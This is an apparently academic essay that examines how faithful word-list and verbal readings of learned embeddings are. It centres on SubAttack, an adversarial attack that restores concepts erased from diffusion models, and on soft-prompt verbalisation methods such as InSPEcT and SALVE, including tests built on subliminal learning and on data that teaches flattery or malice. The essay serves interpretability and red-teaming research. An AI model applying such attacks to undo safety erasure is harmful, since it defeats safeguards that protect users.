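The full sum behind a SubAttack embedding contains hundreds or thousands of words, but readers see only a few dozen. The list is faithful only if those few dozen words make the embedding work, and it can look convincing even if they don't. *The Dual Power of Interpretable Token Embeddings* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the SubAttack paper, reports some of the numbers needed to check this, and a later revision adds more.

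SubAttack freezes the erased model and trains a coefficient network like Conceptor's on 100 pictures from the original model. It then removes the resulting direction from every token embedding and learns the next embedding from what remains, so the five embeddings are perpendicular to one another. Chen and colleagues left out Conceptor's sparsity term because the attack works better without it.

### How much the displayed words carry

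To see how concentrated the sums are, Chen and colleagues scaled each list of coefficients so that the squares add up to 1. They then counted how many of the largest coefficients it takes to reach 0.9, and how many coefficients are at least 0.01. For the first embedding on ESD, the counts were:

| Concept | Tokens needed for 90% of the squares | Tokens with a coefficient of at least 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
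| Church | 547 | 885 |
| Van Gogh | 668 | 1,023 |

The word clouds in the paper come from the 50 tokens with the largest coefficients in each embedding. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the total these 50 hold, but the counts give bounds on it. For "church", the top 547 tokens hold at least 90%. The top 50 are at least as large on average as the rest of that group, so they hold at least $0.9 \times 50/547$, or 8%. Tokens 51 to 546 each have a coefficient of at least 0.01, which leaves at most 85% for the top 50. That range is too wide to be of much use, but knowing the largest coefficient could narrow it. If it were 0.08, for example, the top 50 could hold at most $50 \times 0.08^2$, or 32%.

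Even an exact share of the squares would be only a rough measure. The squared length of the embedding is

$$\lVert v\rVert^2 = \sum_i r_i^2\lVert e_i\rVert^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} r_ir_j\,(e_i\cdot e_j),$$

and the squared coefficients capture only the first sum, and that only if all tokens have the same length. The second sum is zero when the tokens are perpendicular, but related words usually aren't. Suppose one token of length 1 has a coefficient of 0.7 and 51 others, also of length 1, have 0.1 each. The first token then holds 49% of the squares. If the 51 others have a cosine of just 0.1 with each other and are perpendicular to the first, their sum is 1.75 long, and the first token accounts for only 14% of the squared length of $v$. Many small coefficients on similar words can outweigh a large one.

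The cosine between the sum of the top 50 words and the full sum would be a better measure, since it accounts for the overlaps. Conceptor's sparsity term keeps this cosine high. What Chefer and colleagues found without that term gives reason to doubt that the cosine is high in SubAttack.

Chen and colleagues ran one direct test, which covered only sexual content on ESD. They kept the largest coefficients of the embedding, set the rest to zero and generated pictures. A few dozen tokens had a weak effect, and the effect kept growing until the sum included about 1,500 tokens. That is close to the 1,455 tokens that account for 90% of the sum of squared coefficients for this embedding. Dropping tokens also shortens the vector, so scaling each truncated sum back to the original length would show whether the missing words matter for their direction or only for the length they add. Without that rescaling,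 the top 50 words don't reproduce the effect on the only concept tested so far.

Chen and colleagues reduce the tokens to their stems and draw the most frequent stems in the word clouds, so a large word is one that occurs often, not necessarily one with a large coefficient. CLIP's vocabulary has several spellings and forms of many words, which gives those words more chances to be counted.

From the second embedding on, a listed word may even have a negative weight. Let $v_1=\sum_i \alpha_i e_i$ be the first embedding. The second is a sum of tokens from which the direction of $v_1$ has been removed, and one can rewrite it in terms of the original tokens:

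$$v_2=\sum_i \beta_i\left(e_i-\frac{v_1\cdot e_i}{\lVert v_1\rVert^2}\,v_1\right)=\sum_i(\beta_i-c\,\alpha_i)\,e_i, \qquad c=\frac{v_1\cdot\sum_i\beta_i e_i}{\lVert v_1\rVert^2}.$$

The network keeps $\beta_i$ non-negative, but $\beta_i-c\,\alpha_i$ can still be negative. For example, if "abbey" had a coefficient of 0.08 in the first embedding and 0.05 in the second, and $c$ were 0.9, its weight in terms of the real word would be −0.022. The cloud would show "abbey" even though the vector subtracts it. A reader who wants to interpret the words literally should therefore use the first embedding.

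Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, are more open about a similar gap. They studied CoOp, which learns prompt vectors to improve CLIP's image classification, and applied the SpLiCE decomposition to the text encoder's output for each class. It took about 450 words to match the output with a cosine of 0.98. They list ten words per class and say they did not evaluate how much of the prompt those ten account for.

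### Words chosen before the search

Like Conceptor, SubAttack by default searches only the 5,000 tokens that CLIP rates as most similar to the target concept, so some related words are bound to appear. Suppose 1,000 of the 49,408 tokens in the full vocabulary concern religion, and all of them are among the 5,000 selected for "church". Fifty tokens drawn at random from the selection would include about ten religious ones, while fifty from the full vocabulary would include about one. The selection alone could therefore explain a cloud with ten religious words. Chen and colleagues need to report whether related words are more common in the top 50 than in the 5,000, and they don't.

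They did vary the size of the vocabulary, for sexual content on ESD. Without an attack, the rate was 18.78%.

| Tokens available | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 43.33 |
| 500 | 81.67 |
| 5,000 (default) | 97.56 |
| 10,000 | 70 |
| Full vocabulary | 28.33 |

The full vocabulary contains the 5,000, so the network could in principle give every other token a coefficient of zero and get the same embedding. The fall at the end therefore happens because the search doesn't find that solution, not because the right words are missing. Chen and colleagues describe 5,000 as the best balance between diversity and a feasible optimisation, which is fair for someone building an attack. For someone using the words to interpret the embedding, it means that the method succeeds mainly after a person has narrowed the search.

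The drop may be even more serious than it seems. All the rates in the table except the default one are multiples of 1/60, which suggests that they come from a test with 60 pairs instead of 900. If so, 28.33% has a standard error of nearly 6 points and is hard to distinguish from no attack. The test also covers only one concept on one erased model, and a longer search with the full vocabulary might do better.

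The selection also affects how to read the sparsity counts. The paper notes that CLIP's vocabulary has more than 40,000 tokens, so 547 is only about 1% of it. But if the embedding came from the default search, only 5,000 tokens could have had any weight, and 547 is 11% of those. If the counts came from a search of the full vocabulary instead, they probably describe an attack that mostly fails. The paper doesn't specify which search produced the counts, though the default is more likely.

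If 5,000 tokens had random positive coefficients drawn from half of a bell curve, about 2,200 of them would account for 90% of the sum of squares, and about 2,400 would have coefficients of at least 0.01. The embedding for "church" is about four times as concentrated as that, so some tokens do stand out. Later embeddings are less concentrated. When Chen and colleagues continued the search for sexual content far beyond the usual five embeddings, the number of tokens needed to reach 90% rose from 1,455 for the first to 2,062 for the hundredth and 2,115 for the two-hundredth, which also had 2,326 coefficients of at least 0.01. They attribute the rise to later attacks needing more complex associations with the concept. But the figures for the later embeddings are almost what random coefficients would give, so a top-50 list from one of them would mean very little.

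Kamiya and colleagues' results suggest that when nobody selects the vocabulary for the target, unrelated words can rank highly. They used the same 10,000 words, the most frequent ones in a large collection of image captions, for every class. For a class of satellite images called "Annual Crop Land", the original prompt gave words like "farmland" and "crops". After training, both had dropped below rank 100, and "defend" and "baseman" were in the top ten. Yet the learned prompts raised accuracy on the satellite dataset by 60.3 percentage points. For a Fiat convertible, "fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top, but "poles" and "typewriter" moved up.

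On average over 11 datasets, only 1.6 of the ten highest-weighted words remained in the top ten after training. Kamiya and colleagues caution that similar words can replace one another, so some of this turnover may come from instability in the decomposition. The general vocabulary may also have too few words for satellite images. In addition, they decompose the encoder's output, whereas SubAttack works with its input. But if they had allowed only words close to "crop land", the list would have looked sensible after training too, because it would have excluded words like "baseman".

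### Does being a sum of words limit the vector?

Being a sum of words tells us something about an attack vector only to the extent that this requirement rules other vectors out.

The number of parameters doesn't suggest much of a limit. SubAttack's coefficient network turns 768 inputs into 100 intermediate values and then into one coefficient, so it has about 77,000 parameters, compared with 768 for an ordinary textual inversion embedding. But the network's output is still added up into a single vector of 768 numbers, and the extra parameters can't take that vector outside the non-negative sums of the tokens. The limit therefore depends on how much of the space those sums cover. As explained earlier, they cover all of it unless some direction has a dot product of zero or more with every token. Such a direction could easily exist for 5,000 tokens chosen for their similarity to one concept,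 but one has to check.

Checking this takes little compute. One can take an embedding from an unrestricted attack, find the non-negative sum of the same 5,000 tokens closest to it, and do the same for random vectors of equal length. If all the fits are nearly perfect, the requirement excludes nothing. If the attack embedding fits well and the random vectors fit badly, that would be evidence that attacks on "church" are made of words like these.

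Without that check, success rates give some indirect evidence. On ESD, SubAttack brought back churches in 91.33% of pairs, compared with 82.00% for the unrestricted textual inversion attack. For Van Gogh, the rates were 81.00% and 75.22%. Chen and colleagues infer that the linear structure improves performance as well as making the embedding interpretable. But SubAttack gets five attempts at each pair and the unrestricted attack gets one.

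Their own ablation suggests the opposite. When they dropped the requirement that the five embeddings be perpendicular, success for sexual content on ESD fell from 97.56% to 78.33%, below the 85.11% achieved by a single unrestricted embedding. Without that requirement, the five sums also did worse than the unrestricted embedding on UCE and SPM. So a sum of words seems to be a somewhat weaker attack than an unrestricted embedding, and the advantage in the headline figures comes from having several different attempts. The ablation doesn't show whether the better embeddings cannot be written as sums of the words, or whether the coefficient network just has trouble finding them. Given what happened with the full vocabulary, I would not rule out the second.

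### Running the search again

A word list that changes completely with a new random start can't describe the erased model. Chen and colleagues tested reproducibility for sexual content on ESD. They split the 100 training pictures into halves in three ways and ran the search on each half with three random starts, for 18 runs in total. Each run produced 100 perpendicular embeddings.

To compare two runs, they used projection overlap. Each run's 100 embeddings span a subspace with 100 of the 768 dimensions. If $U$ and $V$ are matrices whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 spanning the two subspaces, the overlap is

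$$\frac{\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2}{r}, \qquad r=100,$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between every column of $U$ and every column of $V$. In other words, one takes a direction from the first subspace, projects it onto the second, and asks how much of its squared length survives on average. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two random subspaces it is $r/768$, or 0.13, because a random subspace with 13% of the dimensions captures 13% of a vector's squared length on average.

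| Comparison | Pairs of runs | Projection overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same pictures, different start | 18 | 0.320 |
| Different pictures, same start | 9 | 0.312 |
| Different pictures, different start | 18 | 0.312 |
| Random subspaces | – | 0.130 |

The runs are clearly more similar to each other than random subspaces are, and the similarity varies very little from pair to pair. Changing the pictures as well as the random start makes little further difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the runs recover a reproducible structure, though not a unique or complete representation of the concept.

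However, the agreement is modest. On average, 69% of the squared length of a direction from one run lies outside the other run's subspace. An overlap of 0.31 would result if the two runs shared about 23 directions exactly and the other 77 were unrelated, or if all 100 directions matched moderately well, each at an angle of 56 degrees. Distinguishing between these cases would require the individual angles, because the average is the same in both.

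More importantly, 0.13 may be the wrong baseline. It is the overlap expected if a random search could end up anywhere in the 768 dimensions with equal ease. SubAttack builds all its embeddings from the same 5,000 tokens, and if those tokens vary mostly along some directions, two runs will tend to use those directions whatever the concept is. If the tokens varied mainly in about 320 dimensions, random 100-dimensional subspaces of that space would overlap by 0.31, which would explain the result without reference to the erased concept. Two runs with the same vocabulary and different target concepts would provide a much better baseline.

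The overlap also compares subspaces rather than words. The same plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and each pair would give different vectors with different top words. Conceptor's robustness test counted how many words reappeared, which is a more direct check on the word lists. Chen and colleagues report neither such a count nor the overlap of just the first few embeddings.

Success rates were fairly stable across the 18 runs. Chen and colleagues tested the first 30 embeddings from each run on the same 60 pairs, where the erased model produced the concept 15% of the time without an attack. A pair counts as a success if any of the embeddings works:

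| Embeddings tried | Mean success rate (%) | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 78.0 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 81.9 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 86.6 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 88.7 | 5.9 |

Chen and colleagues write that the variation between runs decreases as directions accumulate, but it rises slightly up to ten embeddings and falls only after that. With five independent attempts, each with a 61.7% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded on 99% of pairs. The actual rate was 78.0%, so the later embeddings are weaker or fail on the same pairs as the first.

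The usual five embeddings also did much worse here than in the main experiment, where they reached 97.56%, more than two standard deviations above the average of the 18 runs here. These runs had half as many training pictures and a different, small set of test pairs, which may explain the gap. The main result could also have come from a lucky run.

These measures all concern what the embeddings do. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Eighteen runs could bring the concept back equally often and still produce eighteen different lists of words.

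### Lists that random numbers can produce

Research on sparse autoencoders shows why decomposition methods need controls. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from 3,200 known features so that they could check which ones the autoencoders found. When the features varied in frequency, as they do in practice, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

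They then trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions in which an important part was random. In one version, each feature had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal training. They did as well at causal editing, which means changing features to alter a specific fact in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). A decomposition can therefore look meaningful and pass an intervention test while capturing little about the model.

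A decomposition method can also return a plausible list for a vector it isn't suited to. Mayne and colleagues gave their sparse autoencoder a vector of zeros and got nearly the same decomposition as for their steering vector. Steering vectors are much shorter than the activations the autoencoder was trained on, so its built-in offset determined the result. Making the steering vector longer didn't solve the problem, because the subtraction that produces such vectors also removes components that ordinary activations always have. Adversarial embeddings are unusual inputs too. When one is decomposed after it has been learned, also decomposing a zero vector and a few random vectors of the same length as the embedding would show which words appear every time and are therefore less trustworthy as explanations.

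SubAttack doesn't take a finished vector as input, but its untrained coefficient network is a close equivalent to the zero vector. The untrained network's top 50 words for "church" would depend on the 5,000 selected tokens and the random weights, and might well include "abbey" and "mary", which also appear in SubAttack's results for churches. Only the difference between this list and the trained network's list can be due to the erased model.

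### Four controls for SubAttack

Chen and colleagues report none of the following controls. These would need little compute, since learning one embedding takes about eight minutes on a single GPU and a few dozen test pairs would be enough to see a large effect.

One test shuffles the coefficients among the tokens at random and scales the sum to the original length. On average, a shuffled sum points in the same direction as the unweighted sum of all 5,000 tokens. If it still makes the model generate churches, the effect comes from the vocabulary, and the weights in the list mean little. A stricter version shuffles coefficients only among tokens with about the same CLIP similarity to "church", which tests whether the network has learned anything beyond that similarity.

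**An unrelated target.** This test would learn an embedding for another erased concept from the 5,000 tokens selected for "church". Parachutes would suit it well because SubAttack, with its own vocabulary, raised their rate on ESD from 4% to 88.67%. Garbage trucks reached only 31.33%, which leaves less room for a decline. If the church tokens also bring back parachutes, the method will list religious words for an embedding that produces parachutes, much like the embeddings near "strawberry" that produce a sombrero. If they don't, that would support the method, because it would mean that the words have to fit the concept. This test is probably the most informative of the four.

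**Deleting the top words.** One test is to set the 50 largest coefficients to zero and generate the same pictures again. As with the names in Conceptor's lists, the fair comparison is with removing other tokens whose sum is equally long. One can then take the 50 words out of the vocabulary and learn a new embedding. The first step tests whether this particular embedding depends on the words, and the second tests whether the attack can work without them. A developer has to know the second result before adding the words to a list of concepts to erase. If a new embedding without "abbey", "mary" and "kirk" works just as well, erasing those words won't repair the model.

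In a blind guessing test, people who don't know the target see the list and choose from ten concepts, including close alternatives such as a monastery, a wedding and Christmas. The test is blind because it's easy to find connections when one already knows the answer. In SubAttack's results for churches, Chen and colleagues read "rom" as Rome and "kirk" as the Scots word for church, but "kirk" is also a common name, as is "abby", which they group with "abbey". Participants in Conceptor's user study had an easier task because they saw the pictures while they judged the words. Some of the lists should come from untrained networks and from the parachute experiment. If people pick "church" for those as often as for the real lists, they are recognising the selected vocabulary.

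## Turning an embedding into sentences

A weighted list of words can suggest a subject, but it can't express an instruction such as "answer in one sentence" or "use only the digits 6 and 7". Soft prompts for language models often work like such instructions, so a reading in full sentences would be more useful. One way to get one is to search only among prompts made of real tokens, which are already text. Another is to keep the learned embedding and have a language model describe it. Such a description, or verbalisation, is usually much easier to read, but this also makes it easier to believe when it's wrong.

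### Searching among real tokens

Anyone can type a prompt made of real tokens, so it needs no translation, but searching for one is much harder. There are about $10^{141}$ possible prompts of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it is only a rough guide to what happens when one token replaces another.

PEZ, one of Conceptor's competitors in the previous comparison, keeps a continuous vector $P$ for each position but computes the gradient of the loss $L$ at the nearest token:

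$$P^{(t+1)} = P^{(t)} - \alpha\,\nabla L\big(\operatorname{proj}(P^{(t)})\big)$$

The function $\operatorname{proj}$ replaces each vector with its nearest token embedding, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Small steps add up in $P$ until a different token becomes the nearest.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) includes three other methods in its comparison. PGD (projected gradient descent) represents each position as a weighted average of token embeddings and gradually pushes the weights towards a single token. GBDA learns a probability for every token at every position and lowers the average loss of prompts drawn from those probabilities. GCG starts with a complete string, uses the gradient to shortlist single-token replacements, and keeps whichever works best.

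All four tend to return gibberish because their loss measures only how well a prompt works. Readable strings are a tiny fraction of all strings. Even when a readable prompt works well, many unreadable ones probably work about as well, and a search that ignores readability is far more likely to find one of those.

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* tries to correct this by requiring both faithfulness, meaning that the text captures what the soft prompt does, and scrutability, meaning that a person can understand the text. It proposes measuring faithfulness by the distance between the soft prompt and the text's tokens, or by how much the model's outputs or performance change when those tokens replace the soft prompt. It measures scrutability by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability. A prompt made of real tokens is automatically faithful, so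 only its perplexity has to be lowered.

The main experiment used RLPrompt, which finds prompts by reinforcement learning. The task was to rate film reviews as positive or negative, with or without a penalty on perplexity:

| Tokens | Perplexity penalty | Accuracy (%) | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 5 | small | 71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
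| 15 | none | 78 | Platform Offline Remote Student Station … |
| 15 | small | 69 | Site Site Site Manager Manager … |

The penalty lowered accuracy by 9 or 10 points and still didn't produce a readable prompt. One reason may be that a text can have low perplexity without meaning anything. In the last example, after several repetitions of "Manager", another one is easy to predict. The paper concludes that perplexity may be a flawed substitute for readability.

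It also reports that PEZ failed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 38% with PEZ, the same as with no prompt, and 62% with a soft prompt. But about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model would score about 38% by always answering "no" and about 62% by always answering "yes". The soft prompt may only make the model answer "yes" every time, which makes this a poor test of PEZ.

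### Patching a soft prompt into a second run

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces InSPEcT, a method that gets the model to describe a soft prompt without changing the prompt. InSPEcT runs the model twice. In the first run, the model processes the soft prompt, and the program saves the internal vectors at those positions in one layer. The second run starts from ordinary text: a few example descriptions of unrelated tasks, followed by one placeholder token for each vector in the soft prompt. At a chosen layer, the program replaces the placeholders' internal vectors with the saved ones. The model then continues the text, ideally by describing the soft prompt's task in the same style as the examples.

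Ramati and colleagues used two Llama models and the five classification tasks from the Prompt Waywardness paper. For each task they trained twelve soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors and saved copies during training. For a prompt that sorted news, InSPEcT produced "Sports? Technology? Business? World?", which includes all four topics. Descriptions included more of the correct labels as the soft prompts became more accurate, and longer prompts also gave better descriptions.

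The example descriptions are all of classification tasks, so the output will probably describe one too, whatever vectors the program inserts. This makes the improvement during training better evidence than any single description, because the examples stayed comparable while the soft prompt changed. Ramati and colleagues left out the results for one of the five tasks, TREC, because its accuracy and descriptions were both poor, so the results look better than they would with all five.

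They also used InSPEcT to look for shortcuts in soft prompts trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Some words in SNLI occur unusually often with one of these answers. For instance, "outside" is associated with second sentences that follow from the first. When prompted for the features the task depends on, the model produced such words more often after training than before, while two comparison groups of words became slightly rarer.

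Ramati and colleagues then checked the predictions. If 65% of the pairs containing "outside" belong to the associated class and the model predicts that class for 70%, the bias is 5 points. The bias was generally positive when the description contained biased words and centred on zero when it didn't. This result is useful because it links the text to something the soft prompt does. However, the evidence is weaker than the very small p-value suggests, because it comes from successive copies of only ten prompts. Biased words and prediction bias could also both increase with training without one explaining the other. The researchers say that one could test for causation by editing a description, turning it back into a soft prompt and seeing whether the performance changes.

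InSPEcT needs no training, but its output depends heavily on the choice of two layers. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, searched all 1,024 pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and found that most gave nonsense. They picked the best pair by comparing the outputs with known task descriptions. Someone with an unknown embedding has no such description, so they would have to choose the layers using other embeddings whose purpose is known.

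### Asking what a new word means

A simpler method is to put the learned embedding into a question. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to Gemma 3 4B and trained only its embedding. They used training examples that paired requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" with answers that had the intended property. They then asked the model for synonyms of the word or a longer description of it.

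They tested the replies by plug-in evaluation, in which the description or synonym replaces the new word in the prompt. The table gives the effect as a percentage of the difference between the model's usual answers and the training examples:

| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36 | 39 | −1 |
| Short | 105 | 110 | 36 |
| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
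| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 17 |
| Refusing | 95 | 76 | 23 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 13 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 |

A long description usually worked nearly as well as the embedding. The exception was the description of frequent use of "like", a habit of style that the model could apparently reproduce more easily than describe. Single words did much worse, and even the best synonym from each list closed only 39% of the gap on average.

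Plug-in evaluation can favor an inaccurate description, as the last property illustrates. For a word trained on incorrect answers, the model's description mentioned truncated sentences, missing words and random characters. That description could produce answers that score as very wrong, but are wrong in a different way from the training examples. The score would miss this difference, so one should also compare the answers themselves with the training examples.

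A reading can also work without making sense to people. One synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Google's larger model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. Because "a lack answer" is odd English, other nouns in its place might also shorten answers, which would make "lack" less special. Still, the example shows that discarding implausible words from a reading may remove ones that work.

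### The embedding needs its usual surroundings

Whether a model can describe an embedding depends on how the embedding was trained. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* returned to the soft prompt for "Be concise", whose nearest tokens included "London". The paper placed the prompt before a message, as in training, and asked the model what it meant. The answers included "Rewrite", and one contained "concise", but in a muddled sentence. A prompt that made the model respond in Spanish got descriptions written in Spanish, so it affected their language instead of being described in them.

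New soft prompts were then trained inside phrases such as "Be ___" and "You should ___". The first now yielded "Be concise." and the other "Speak in Spanish.", probably because the model already processes that position as the content of a command. The framed prompt for conciseness activated 36 of the 532 features that the real instruction activates, compared with 5 for the ordinary prompt. This is a clear improvement, but most of the features were still missing.

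A harder target was a dramatic literary style that the author had produced by changing the model's activations directly. Framing the prompt lowered its match with this behaviour from 76% to 66%, but made the descriptions clearer. One was "Emulate J.G. Ballard". Another was "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos", a writer who doesn't exist, though the invented name still gives a rough idea of the style.

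We can try to restore the context in which an embedding works, even if someone else made it and we can't choose its training phrases. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) demonstrates this with soft prompts of ten vectors that made a small model add or multiply a list of numbers. When asked about the vectors alone, the model produced incoherent text, including fragments of Hebrew and Greek. All 40 vectors from the four trained prompts had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

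When the question included two numbers after the soft prompt, as in training, the descriptions became sensible. The addition prompt gave a question about the sum of 53 and 93, and the multiplication prompt gave "Multiply 53 by 93." The numbers alone could have suggested arithmetic, but not which operation. The method still wasn't fully reliable. One addition prompt produced correct answers to 96% of its problems, but the model often described the prompt's task as completing a sequence.

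### Recovering a prompt that researchers know

These examples are easier to judge when a correct answer exists. Hu and colleagues built a test with a known answer based on subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a preference to another through data that seem unrelated to that preference. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a system prompt telling it to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. Fine-tuning another copy on those numbers can make it prefer the same animal. They instead kept the model fixed and looked for the system prompt that best explained the numbers.

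In theory, the data identify the prompt. Let $s^*$ be the true prompt, $s$ a candidate and $x$ a list of numbers to continue. With unlimited data, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(s)=\mathbb E_x\,H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\big)+\mathbb E_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big).$$

The entropy $H$ doesn't depend on the candidate, and the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero for the true prompt, so no other prompt can have a lower loss. Under mild conditions, every other prompt has a higher one. The actual datasets had 10,000 examples each, and the sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens, so this guarantee holds only approximately. It also doesn't help a program search the many possible prompts for the true one.

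The SALVE method starts by training a soft prompt of 128 vectors in the position of the system prompt. It then prompts the same model to repeat its system prompt. The reply is often generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant", so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of twelve rounds, it generates 16 continuations for each of the four best texts so far. It inserts every candidate as an ordinary system prompt, measures the loss on 256 training examples and keeps the four with the lowest loss. The result is the text with the lowest loss from any round.

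SALVE extends LARGO, which Ran Li, Hao Wang and Chengzhi Mao developed in 2025 to make adversarial text fluent, not to interpret it. Like SALVE, LARGO trains a soft prompt and asks the model to put it into words, but it then uses the resulting text as the starting point for another soft prompt. Hu and colleagues ran LARGO for 13 rounds.

They tested each method five times on each of four animals: cat, dog, eagle and owl. They recorded whether the recovered text named the animal, and how often the model then gave that animal as its favourite:

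| Prompt or method | Loss on new data | Runs that named the animal | Animal given as favourite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 0.410 | – | 98 |
| Empty prompt | 0.523 | – | 4 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7 |
| PGD | 0.461 | 0 of 20 | 7 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9 |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88 |

All these methods minimised the same loss. GBDA closed 63% of the gap in loss between the empty prompt and the true one, while SALVE closed 76%. Yet GBDA's prompts hardly changed the model's favourite animal. A text can evidently explain much of the data without containing the preference, so the loss alone doesn't show whether a reading is right.

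GBDA's best prompt for cats contained "Animals", "likes" and "loving" among a lot of nonsense. "Animals" also appeared in its best prompt for owls, so it doesn't single out cats, though these words might seem revealing to someone who already knew the answer. Versions of GCG and GBDA that favoured fluent text produced somewhat more readable strings, but they had a higher loss and still never named the animal. In a separate method, OPRO, GPT-5.4 mini proposed prompts from examples and earlier scores. It also failed in all 20 runs, mostly proposing plausible instructions about continuing numbers.

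The difference between 18 and 17 runs is too small to rank SALVE above LARGO. A version of SALVE that chose the best of many complete descriptions also named the animal in 18 runs. The successful methods differ from the others in that they train a soft prompt without restrictions and have the model describe it. The sentence-by-sentence search mainly lowered the loss a little further.

LARGO's errors show that a fluent reading can mislead. It named the owl in only two of five runs, and the owl prompt with the lowest loss expressed admiration for cats. A reader couldn't tell from that text that it was wrong. A quick check would be to ask the model for its favourite animal twice, once with the original soft prompt and once with the description instead. A mismatch would expose the error.

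Real-token methods sometimes do better. In another test, Hu and colleagues instructed the model to use only numbers made of the digits 6 and 7, which was obvious from the data. OPRO recovered the instruction in all five runs and GCG in four, though GCG's best prompt was still mostly gibberish around the words "digits", "ONLY", "6" and "7". PGD's prompts mentioned the digits in two runs and GBDA's in one. SALVE and LARGO succeeded every time. Verbalisation is most useful when the outputs don't openly display the behaviour, since reading them may be enough when they do.

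Hu and colleagues also applied SALVE to pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which another method had selected to teach flattery or malicious behaviour indirectly. A language model read each recovered prompt and predicted what behaviour the data would teach. For almost every model tested, at least one of three runs gave a prompt that often led to a correct prediction. On randomly selected pairs, SALVE almost always returned generic prompts that didn't lead to predictions of flattery or malice, which shows that the predictions depended on the data. The recovered prompts still contained invented material, such as a digression into carbohydrates in one prompt for flattery.

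SALVE chooses its final text by how well it fits the training data, not by how well it matches the soft prompt. Someone with an unknown embedding and no data could adapt this method by generating responses with the embedding in place and using them as the dataset. The argument about the true prompt would then apply only in part, because there may be no text that does exactly what the embedding does.

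### Training a translator

The verbalisation methods described so far all rely on a model being able to describe embeddings without being trained to. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to do this. They made 20-vector soft prompts for hundreds of language tasks, paired each with a written description of its task, and trained the model to produce the description from the vectors. They then tested the model on 96 tasks it hadn't seen.

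The main test prompted the original model with each description and scored the answers by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer's word sequence they contain. The descriptions scored 0.22, or about 32% of the soft prompts' average, compared with 13% for InSPEcT. About 84% of the descriptions did at least as well as a generic request to predict the output.

The 32% is hard to interpret without knowing what a perfect description would achieve. Correct task descriptions did only slightly better than the translator's on the test tasks, and on the training tasks the original instructions scored just 0.236. Most of the gap to the soft prompt therefore seems to come from the limits of written instructions for this model, not from translation errors. However, the score of 0.22 came from sampling several descriptions and keeping the one that worked best on training examples. Without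 this selection, the score was 0.18.

A second translator, trained only on classification, shows more directly that the vectors contain information about the task. For unseen tasks, it named 80% of the correct labels, such as "antiviral" and "antibiotic" for a task about medicines. It sometimes named all the labels even when the soft prompt classified fewer than half of the examples correctly. This differs from Ramati and colleagues' finding that better prompts are easier to describe. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that a soft prompt may contain the right instructions even when a small model can't carry them out. Some of the tasks also had labels that were almost impossible to tell apart, which would lower accuracy without making the labels harder to name.

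The general translator's output is as fluent when it fails as when it succeeds. For the task of rating film reviews on a five-point scale, it described sorting messages into invitations, requests to retweet and information. For Subj, it correctly named "subjective" and "objective" but described the texts as Amazon food reviews, when they are about films. The wrong details probably come from other tasks in its training data, since a translator learns what task descriptions usually look like and can use those patterns to fill gaps in the evidence.

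It also learned only to name tasks, because its training descriptions didn't explain how a soft prompt solves them. It could report that a prompt classifies reviews, but not that the prompt relies on a shortcut. InSPEcT's results on SNLI are less polished but come closer to showing how a prompt solves its task.

### The same description without the embedding

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* provides the most direct test of how much an embedding contributes to its own description. The researchers trained soft prompts of one to three vectors to help a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, find objects in specialised images, with ten training images for each of 20 datasets. Their procedure, SOFT2HARD, gives the model the training images and the soft prompt, and asks it to describe the objects. The model then condenses these descriptions into one written instruction,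 which the researchers test without the soft prompt.

They also ran the whole procedure with the soft prompt left out from the beginning. Scores for finding objects run from 0 to 100:

| Input at test time | Average score |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 |
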